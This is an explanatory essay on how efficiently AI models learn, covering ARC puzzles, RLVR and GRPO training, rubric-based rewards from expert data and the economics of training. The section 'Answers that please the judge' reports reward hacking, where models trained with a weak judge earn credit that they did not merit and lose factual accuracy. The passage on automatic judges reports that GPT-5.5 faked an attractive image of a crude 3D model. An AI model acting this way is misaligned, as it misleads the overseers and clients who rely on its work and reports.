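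Beger and colleagues tested whether models that fill in the right grid can also use the puzzle's rule in other ways. They asked five models to write a program for each rule, tell correct examples from wrong ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. On the public training puzzles, the models passed all five tests for 21 to 58 per cent of puzzles, which was 25 to 52 points below their ordinary scores. The researchers then made 50 new puzzles, and no model passed all five tests on more than 8 per cent of them.

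These low figures partly reflect the difficulty of passing five tests in a row. A model that passed each test 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five about a third of the time. But the models also made mistakes that contradicted rules they had written correctly. When a model produced a correct program but got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program in only 21 per cent of cases on the public puzzles and 17 per cent on the new ones.

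A person who could do the puzzle would probably pass most of these tests. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, though, because each test began in a new context, so they had to work out the rule again every time, while a person would remember it. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. People learn wrong rules too, and the models found people's wrong answers the hardest to reject, accepting between 47 and 71 per cent of them on the new puzzles. The study by Beger and colleagues is good evidence that the models of early 2026 learned rules unreliably, but it gives no human scores for the five tests, so it doesn't show how much more reliable people are.

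ARC-AGI-3 gives better evidence of learning during the test. Its games are hidden, and the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning. EMPA also learned games as sets of rules, but its designers gave it the objects and the language for describing rules, whereas a model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to find both in a grid of colours.

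The effect of memory also suggests that the model learns during play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. In one public game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. Its parameters were the same, so the gain came from keeping what it had worked out during play. A model that recognised the game from training would have had much less to gain. Memory also helps with planning, so learning may not account for all of the improvement.

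Counting moves favours a machine that can compute for a long time between them. GPT-6 Astra may evaluate far more possibilities before each move than a person does, which raises the same question as EfficientZero V2's imagined practice. The move count also leaves out any similar games in a model's training data. Under Chollet's formula, that earlier practice would belong in the denominator along with the moves.

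The cleanest test would be to train the same large model with and without puzzles of this kind, then compare how many examples each version needs to learn an unfamiliar rule. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck could do something like this only because their networks were small, and they call the cost of retraining large language models prohibitive. Puzzles built on concepts missing from the training data would also help. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

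Results so far show that much of the small networks' success comes from bulk practice and built-in assumptions. The large models probably benefit from bulk practice too, but it seems to have taught them to learn new rules quickly as well as to recognise old ones. This weakens Patel's claim that a pretrained model needs hundreds of teachers for a skill that an educated person picks up from one. A leading model can now learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. But the rules of such a game fit on a page of notes and every move gets an immediate response, whereas much professional knowledge is too large for a page and the consequences of a mistake may take months to appear.

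## Mathematics and programming: training with an answer key

Mathematics and programming require far more knowledge than a puzzle or a small game, but a computer can still check much of the work immediately. Many maths problems have a single number as the answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. Developers use these answer keys in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

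### One round of practice

A common form of RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The original version scored attempts with a trained network, but in RLVR a verifier does that job. One round on one problem goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the problem, say 16. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
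2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make every token of an above-average attempt slightly more likely and every token of a below-average attempt slightly less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps the model from moving too far at once.

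Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets 3.87. *G3PO* (2026) points out that a lone success counts for more in a larger group. In a group of 64, it would get 7.9. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model is likely to do on each problem. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computing.

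The same advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. Only training on many attempts corrects this, because useful steps turn up more often in right solutions than in wrong ones.

### What a grade can teach

When all the attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is wasted with probability

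p^G + (1 − p)^G

The table applies this formula to groups of 16. The last column is 16 times the information in one grade, as calculated with the formula in the first section.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups that teach nothing | Information in 16 grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.003% | 16 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 18.5% | 7.5 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 1.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.4% | 0.18 bits |

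At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the model needs about 63 groups to get one that contains a success. At a success rate of 1 in 2, only one group in about 33,000 is wasted. The model therefore learns most from problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it at that moment.

A grade carries at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half of the remaining possibilities. The text of the attempt adds no outside information, since the model wrote it. Chinchilla's average error of 1.97 nats per token is about 2.8 bits, so a 6,500-token document written by someone else holds around 18,000 bits that the model could not predict, compared with one bit at most for a graded attempt of the same length. The difference in useful information is smaller, because many of those 18,000 bits reflect the writer's choice of words and don't help with mathematics.

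In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by leaving its original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. They cited earlier work which found that such an add-on learns as much from reinforcement learning as the full model does, because each attempt provides so little information.

They also made each grade more informative. Each programming task has several separate requirements, and the reward is the share that the attempt meets. With 12 requirements, the reward can take 13 values, so each grade can carry up to 3.7 bits. The reward drops to zero if the attempt breaks something that worked before, so the model can't earn credit for new features by breaking old ones. Partial credit matters because most failures were near misses. On one set of test tasks, the untrained model's median failed attempt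 passed 86 per cent of the target tests. A pass-or-fail grade would have treated it the same as an attempt that passed none.

Learning one bit per attempt is practical when a computer can generate and check attempts quickly. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 maths problems in about three hours, using eight graphics processors. Their settings imply 61,440 attempts. A teacher who spent five minutes marking each one would need more than two and a half years of full-time work. Training this way would be impractical if grading each attempt required a biopsy.

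Published training runs differ enormously in how they distribute attempts across problems. The table adds two runs that come up again below. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a large collection of maths problems for training, while *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a single problem.

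| Run | Different problems | Attempts in total | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Mehta and colleagues | 1,700 | 14,000 | 8 |
| Yin and colleagues | 5,000 | 61,000 | 12 |
| Sheng and colleagues | about 53,000 | 4.1 million | about 77 |
| *DeepSeekMath*, for one pass | 144,000 | 9.2 million | 64 |

Apart from the one-problem experiment, these runs used far fewer attempts per problem than the hundreds or thousands Patel mentions in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, though the leading companies' runs may be much larger. A student could get through 1,700 or even 5,000 problems in a few years, so the number of problems used in this stage of training can be almost human in scale. But the models had already read an enormous amount of mathematics and code before this stage.

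### Training on one problem

Wang and colleagues asked how few training problems would be enough. They took a small model that had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining and trained it on one problem. The problem asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail, given that pressure grows with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The model made 1,024 attempts at each training step. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 varied problems, rose from 36 per cent to about 74. Training on 1,209 problems gave 75 per cent, and so did training on 7,500.

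The sail problem wasn't hard for the model. Before training, it usually got everything right up to the last step, the cube root of 2,048. The answer key listed 12.8, slightly above the correct value of 12.7, which the model produced in 58 per cent of its attempts before training. Wang and colleagues tried other keys to see how much the answer mattered.

| Answer in the key | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
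| 12.8, as in the original | 74.8 |
| 12.7, the correct value | 73.4 |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0 |
| 929725, an answer that earned almost no rewards | 64.4 |
| No rewards, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4 |

So most of the gain was possible without an answer key. The small bonus for varied output that is usually included in training raised the score by 27 points on its own. The untrained model had often failed to give its answer in the required form, and on one test problem it repeated the word "Highlight" and never answered. Wang and colleagues think much of the gain, including the gain from larger problem sets, came from fixing such failures. The effects overlap, since rewards without the bonus took the score to 71.8. But the key clearly mattered too, because a false answer did more harm when the model could reach it than when it hardly ever did.

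The model was solving the sail problem nearly every time before step 100, yet its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps. Its solutions to the sail problem eventually became gibberish in several languages around the correct calculation, while its answers to the test problems stayed readable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from another model family, gained much less from the same problem, going from 40.8 to 45.8 per cent, but this was still more than it gained from 1,209 problems.

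*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen maths problem can also improve a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects works even better. Training on the sail problem took one example if we count only problems supplied from outside, but 1.9 million if we count the model's graded attempts. Either way, it's hard to believe that the model learned number theory or geometry from a question about a sail, so it must have known most of that already.

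### New skills or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of RLVR in general. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time adds little to pass@1, but the model has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RLVR only makes solutions the model could already find more likely, it should raise pass@1 and barely change pass@256.

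Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR did better on the first attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than the RLVR-trained version did. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

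Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They had a model without RLVR training write solutions to 120 competition problems. At about 4 per cent of tokens, its most likely next token differed from that of the RLVR-trained version, and they inserted the trained version's token instead.

| Method | Problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% |
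| Untrained model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the untrained model's own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

One word at the start recovered about a third of the gain. The effect seems to be more than stylistic, because each inserted token changes everything that follows, and the solutions grew to nearly twice their original length. Using the untrained model's own most likely tokens at the same places helped much less, so the gain didn't come simply from making the model commit to its existing top choices. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours outputs the untrained model already rates as likely, and it brought no consistent gain on these problems. RLVR seems to have taught the model a small number of very important decisions.

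Ordinary RLVR struggles with anything truly new, because a problem that the model never solves produces only wasted groups. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this. From the problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, they chose 20 near the edge of its ability and trained it briefly on a teacher's worked solutions. Then they returned to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was an average of 9.8 points higher across five models than before the training. Ordinary RLVR had lowered it by half a point.

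This is compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, who also found that a model can learn new kinds of solutions by imitating a stronger model. It suggests that models are often limited by the lack of a first success, and that a few dozen examples can supply one. However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems that models fail to learn even though some of their attempts earn rewards.

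Some evidence also suggests that RLVR can build new abilities without a teacher. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that 13 of a model's internal features had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions it could not produce before. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 50-step solution about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate per step to 90 per cent, it will complete the solution about once in 200.

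Whether that counts as a new skill depends partly on the definition. The untrained model could do every step, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the whole solution. It remains unclear whether RLVR can also teach skills that the model lacked altogether, according to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026).

### Using old attempts again

Standard GRPO discards each attempt after one update, which seems wasteful when attempts take up so much of the computing. But the model changes with every update, so its old attempts soon stop resembling what it would write now. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by dropping attempts after a certain number of steps. They mixed the remaining ones with fresh attempts and favoured those whose rewards had differed most from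 the group average. This method beat both standard GRPO and simple reuse for models of three sizes.

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reports that a well-designed store of old attempts can greatly reduce the computing used for new ones without making the final model worse. But *ReFlow* (2026) mentions an earlier method whose extra updates on old attempts made training take about 15 per cent longer.

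Sheng and colleagues kept every attempt from a run of 1,000 steps, with 4,096 attempts per step, and then tried to train a fresh copy of the original model from this archive. When they repeated the original updates, which used a close relative of GRPO, the copy's maths score fell almost to zero within 100 steps. These updates make below-average attempts less likely. Once the copy differs slightly from the model that wrote the attempts, this can push the two further apart with every step.

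A much simpler method worked: training the copy to predict the archived attempts, right and wrong alike, without using the grades. Training on the attempts in their original order, with one update per batch, reproduced nearly the whole learning curve. In reverse order, the copy's MATH500 score rose from 57 to 70 per cent in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57 as the copy reached the poor attempts from early in the run.

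For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the copy mostly didn't need the early attempts. Training it repeatedly on the last batch, 0.1 per cent of the archive, brought it within one percentage point of the original run's final performance on three groups of tests. On a set of logic puzzles, the gap shrank from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to get equally close.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into discovering better ways to answer, and that learning them from examples afterwards takes far less. The run took 4.1 million attempts, but another copy of the model could learn the result from 4,096 of them. Some of what looks like slow learning is therefore slow searching, and a person who had to discover long division without a teacher would be slow too. Comparing the copy with a person isn't quite fair to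 people, however, because the copy already shared all of the original model's pretraining, and the attempts were in a style it could easily imitate.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem about the equations for how fluids flow. A month later, the company released 706 significant results at once, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger Navier-Stokes solution.

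On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics and notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof would come in 2050.

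The Riemann proof shows how much an answer key can also help after training. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as slop (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). No referee could have checked a proof that long, yet two organisations that support Lean and its library endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*). Lean can also reject a faulty step as soon as someone writes it, so a long proof gets millions of small checks where a human reader might give one verdict at the end. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about.

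These results rule out the idea that models only repeat solutions they have seen, because nobody had previously published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They also show that a learner can reach the forefront of a field without learning as efficiently as a person. Someone who read thirty pages of mathematics a day for forty years would read about 440,000 pages. A training set of 20 trillion tokens is roughly 75,000 times as long.

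These results are weaker evidence that the answer key made the difference, because mathematics has other advantages too. Its material is text, perception hardly matters and a proof stays valid in every setting. The training experiments isolate the effect of the key better because they compare the same model before and after graded practice. The Riemann result was also partly human work. MoveTheNeedle.news recounts how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting, and it credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams mentions that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft of a rival proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

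### Whether the gains carry over

Williams wonders whether the ability behind such proofs extends much beyond mathematics and code, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Experiments on smaller models partly answer this question.

Gains carry over well from one checkable task to another. Mehta and colleagues trained a model on 1,700 programming tasks, and it improved on all six outside tests they tried. Its score on one set of difficult programming tasks rose from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent. On another set, where each task can take hours, its success rate rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20, though it had never practised on tasks that long. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which builds and sells tasks like these, and they ran each test only once. After comparing the model's solutions from before and after training, they think it mainly learned to finish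 its work. It followed the whole request, tested its program against the request instead of against its own code, and kept track of what had to keep working. These habits would be useful in many jobs, but all six tests had automatic checks.

Yin and colleagues looked at tasks without such checks. They trained copies of one model on either 5,000 maths problems or 5,000 ordinary chat requests. They graded responses with either a verifier or a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences to score whole responses. The chat tests measure how often a language-model judge prefers the trained model's response to a rival's.

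| Practice | Grader | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths practice with a verifier improved programming as much as chat practice did, although the maths problems contained almost no code. It also produced about 45 per cent of the gain on one chat test and 71 per cent on the other. Some of that gain probably came just from practice at giving complete answers, since the untrained model could barely hold a conversation.

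After that, the gains from checkable problems levelled off. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored about the same on chat, at 30.3 and 65.0. On a smaller set of such questions, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 and 7.8 points. The gap on Arena-Hard remained when the scoring adjusted for length and formatting, so these don't explain it. The rest of the improvement required open-ended requests and a grader that could judge them.

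The chat-trained model did nearly as well at mathematics as the maths-trained model, although it never saw a reference answer. An exact answer key may therefore matter less than it seems for ordinary problems, at least in small models. It still helped on the hardest problems, as the maths-trained model solved 14.3 per cent of a set of competition problems and the chat-trained model solved 11.7 per cent. The count of 5,000 requests also leaves out the large collection of human judgements that the reward model learned from. The chat tests record which response a judge prefers, so they don't measure whether practice in mathematics makes a model right more often about a contract or a scan.

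## Office and professional work: training with expert judgement

No program can check whether a contract protects the client or whether a memo reaches the right conclusion. Most professional work is like this, so developers pay experts to write practice tasks, model answers and rubrics. According to Contrary Research, Mercor, one of the firms that recruit these experts, had revenue of $450 million a year in October 2025 and has a pool of over 30,000 experts. Mercor also licenses ready-made collections of tasks. Its *Off-the-shelf data* lists some named after public tests, so scores on those tests may rise faster than models' general ability to do the work.

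### How experts build a dataset

*OfficeTown* (2026) presents a collection of office tasks built for testing, but training collections take much the same form. The makers worked with 71 experts in eight professional fields, whose notes cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 rubric criteria, or about 31 criteria per task. In a separate round, reviewers then looked for criteria that were wrong, redundant or impossible to assess, and for valid solutions that would have lost marks under the rubric. They recorded a verdict on each task and rubric, with reasons and proposed changes. The final collection has only 406 tasks.

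Each of Mercor's tasks also needs a simulated company as its setting, with dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slideshows, as well as email and chat. Many tasks share one company, which spreads the cost of building it.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes a task in which a model must determine whether a company's payments to its shareholders comply with US tax law. An untrained model wrote a professional-looking memo that wrongly cleared the company, because it assumed without checking that the payments matched each shareholder's stake.

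The table shows a made-up rubric for this task, with weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A second language model, the judge, checks whether the memo meets each criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Polished but wrong memo | Correct memo without citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the company broke the rules | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
| Identifies the overpaid shareholder | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
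| Avoids assuming that payments matched stakes | 0.9 (pitfall) | No | Yes |
| Cites the relevant sections of the tax code | 0.7 (important) | No | No |
| Has a clear layout | 0.3 (optional) | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.08** | **0.82** |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the memo meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

reward = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

Here *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the memo meets it and 0 if not. GRPO then trains on this reward instead of a verifier's 0 or 1. Like partial credit in programming, a rubric makes each grade more informative. With 31 equally weighted criteria, a grade can carry up to five bits.

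Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. They used this method to compare ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 health questions. They measured performance on HealthBench, a test that uses rubrics written by doctors.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
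| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert answers seem to have been much more useful for grading than as examples to copy. A model given an expert answer could also write a rubric that worked about as well as a human-written one. This suggests that developers could save experts' time by asking them only for good answers and having a model write the rubrics.

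*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used rubrics written by models. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 to 3,000 examples, and that model beat rival models trained on roughly ten times as many. This suggests that a model can learn something useful from a fairly small number of tasks if the grader is good enough.

### Answers that please the judge

The judge can be wrong, and training rewards the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one. At regular intervals, they asked three leading models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

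With the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The judge often gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, or for just mentioning the right topic. The model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the checkers rejected 15 to 28 per cent of new credits, and this share did not rise.

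Even with a better judge, incomplete rubrics remained a problem. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three leading models to compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The models picked the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but picked the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

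The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. An expert can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead. The longer answers contained more of the listed facts and more false claims.

These results cast some doubt on the HealthBench scores in the table above. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing, and HealthBench gives most of its weight to what an answer includes. Their comparison shows that rubrics help a model satisfy other rubrics, but some of that improvement might disappear if doctors chose the better answer instead. Mahmoud and colleagues also used only models as judges, so their results don't show which answers doctors would choose.

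Automatic judges have also failed on whole projects. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of real freelance jobs, and human graders decide whether a client would accept an AI's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these graders with an AI judge, adjusted to match their verdicts on earlier systems. The AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human graders passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge would have to open the 3D file to catch this, and current AI models are poor at operating 3D software.

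Training on many attempts is therefore riskier here than in mathematics. A proof checker stays reliable however many attempts a model makes, but a model that practises against a rubric for long enough can get worse at the job while its rewards keep rising. Learning from fewer attempts would help, because the model would have less opportunity to exploit the judge, but a better judge would also help.

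### How much expert data one more skill takes

Patel's strongest argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is that evolution and childhood may justify the amount of data used in pretraining, but not the need for hundreds of experts to teach each further skill. He imagines a student who needs a couple of decades' worth of courses and millions of practice tasks to learn to polish a Word file.

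Published training runs are smaller than that. Foody and colleagues trained an open model on 874 tasks in law, banking and consulting, which nearly doubled its score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional work, from a starting point of only 3.8 per cent. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports a later run in which training on 1,928 tasks raised the score of a model with 397 billion parameters from 16.1 to 27.3 per cent. If each expert handled about 15 tasks, as in *OfficeTown*, those tasks would have taken around 130 experts, or 43 per profession.

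A junior analyst who did two such tasks a day would finish 1,928 in just under four years, or about 16 months for each profession. The model therefore trains on roughly as many different tasks as a person might do early in a career. But it makes far more attempts, because it tries each task 16 times in every pass through the collection. One pass would take a person about 62 years at two attempts a day. After this training, the model still failed nearly three quarters of the test tasks.

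Much of what the models learned was also general enough to help in almost any office, not only in law or banking. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) compared another model before and after training on almost 2,000 tasks. The original ran code in 19 per cent of its attempts, often failed to open the right documents and sometimes kept repeating a broken command. The trained version ran code in 98 per cent of attempts and finished in 43 steps on average, down from 72.

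Other results also suggest that an expert's tasks can teach more than one skill. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a model that gained 11.4 percentage points on similar unseen tasks, and 7.4 on a separate customer service test, after a single training pass through a set of tasks with expert rubrics. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) reports that training on tasks written by physicists helped a model solve six science tasks it had failed before, five of them outside physics. If skills carry over this well, the hundredth skill should need less new data than the first. Most of these figures come from firms that sell training data or models, but they would gain little from understating how much data a customer needs.

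In-context learning is a further test of Patel's argument, because it costs almost nothing per skill. It seems to work well for learning to use tools. Before training a smaller model, Mercor repaired faulty software and added instructions, such as a suggestion to use a different program for reading PDFs. These changes raised the model's average score from 22.7 to 28.7 per cent, about as much as one pass of training would have. Some of the gain came from the repairs, which would have helped any learner. But Mercor also gave its trained models an unfamiliar set of tools, and they kept most of their improvement.

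Models have more trouble with conventions that nobody has written down. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of the graphics that their research institute publishes and asked for a new one. The model's chart was cluttered, while a staff designer's was clean and simple. The examples in the prompt were not enough for the model to match the house style, but this isn't a fair test of who learns faster, because the designer had presumably spent much longer with that style.

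Patel is therefore right that AI still needs far more practice than a person to learn further skills, but he seems too pessimistic in picturing hundreds of teachers for every narrow task.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

Patel also gives the best reply to his own argument. Training a person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer would make no sense, because that person could then work on only one project at a time, whereas a model learns the skill once and its developer can use it in billions of sessions.

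A rough calculation shows when this pays. Let *F* be the cost of teaching the skill, *S* the cost of having a person do one task, *k* the cost of checking the model's work and *c* the cost of running the model. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, and a person redoes every failure, the number of sessions needed to break even is

N = F / (pS − k − c)

Suppose 2,000 expert tasks take 20 hours each at $150 an hour, for a total of $6 million, and computing and engineering add $1 million. Suppose also that a person needs four hours at $50 an hour to do the job, and that checking the model's attempt takes half an hour. The trained model that Foody and colleagues studied used about 2 million tokens per task. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so each attempt would cost roughly $18 if nearly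 all of the tokens are input.

| Model's success rate | Saving per session | Sessions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | −$11 | Never |
| 27% | $11 | 640,000 |
| 50% | $57 | 120,000 |
| 90% | $137 | 51,000 |

The two lowest rates are close to the scores of Mercor's large model before and after training. On these assumptions, using the model wasted money before training and saved a little afterwards. That saving also depends on the checker noticing every failure, because a polished memo that wrongly clears a company could cost far more than the four hours of work it saved.

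If a billion sessions used the skill, its $7 million cost would add less than a cent to each. Even if the model learned a hundred times less efficiently and the cost rose to $700 million, it would add only 70 cents per session, so poor sample efficiency hardly matters at that scale. But the billions of sessions cover everything people do with a model, and most skills will be used in only a small share of them.

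Rare tasks are the most obvious exception. For a job that comes up 500 times a year, a model with a 90 per cent success rate would take about a century to pay back the $7 million. A person could learn the same job from a colleague in a few weeks.

Outside experts can't write training tasks about a company's private knowledge, such as its clients, old disputes and unwritten habits, and the company can spread the cost of training only over its own sessions. It can put documents in the prompt instead, but this doesn't help with knowledge that nobody has written down. Adding 100,000 tokens of documents would cost only 80 cents at Fable 5.2's price.

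Developers can also lose money on training for work that changes quickly. With a 50 per cent success rate and 10,000 sessions a month, the skill in the example takes a year to pay for itself. If a new law makes the training tasks obsolete before then, the developer won't recover the cost. Patel also points to jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day, including software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

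For other tasks, even a trained model costs too much to run. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. They built their test around fields where a better model is worth paying for, such as chip design and finance. Developers may also struggle to keep the benefits of the data they buy, since rivals can train on a model's public answers. Patel thinks this is why open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

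### How models do on real work

Measurements of how well AI does professional work disagree, partly because the tasks differ. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and found that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. Yet when the RLI first appeared, the best system completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects to a standard a client would accept. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* points out that experts devised the GDPval tasks, while the RLI uses projects that clients commissioned.

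The RLI has 240 projects, which took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours each, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. They include animation, architecture, audio and data analysis, but exclude work that requires talking to the client. Scores have risen quickly:

| System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best system at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
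| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

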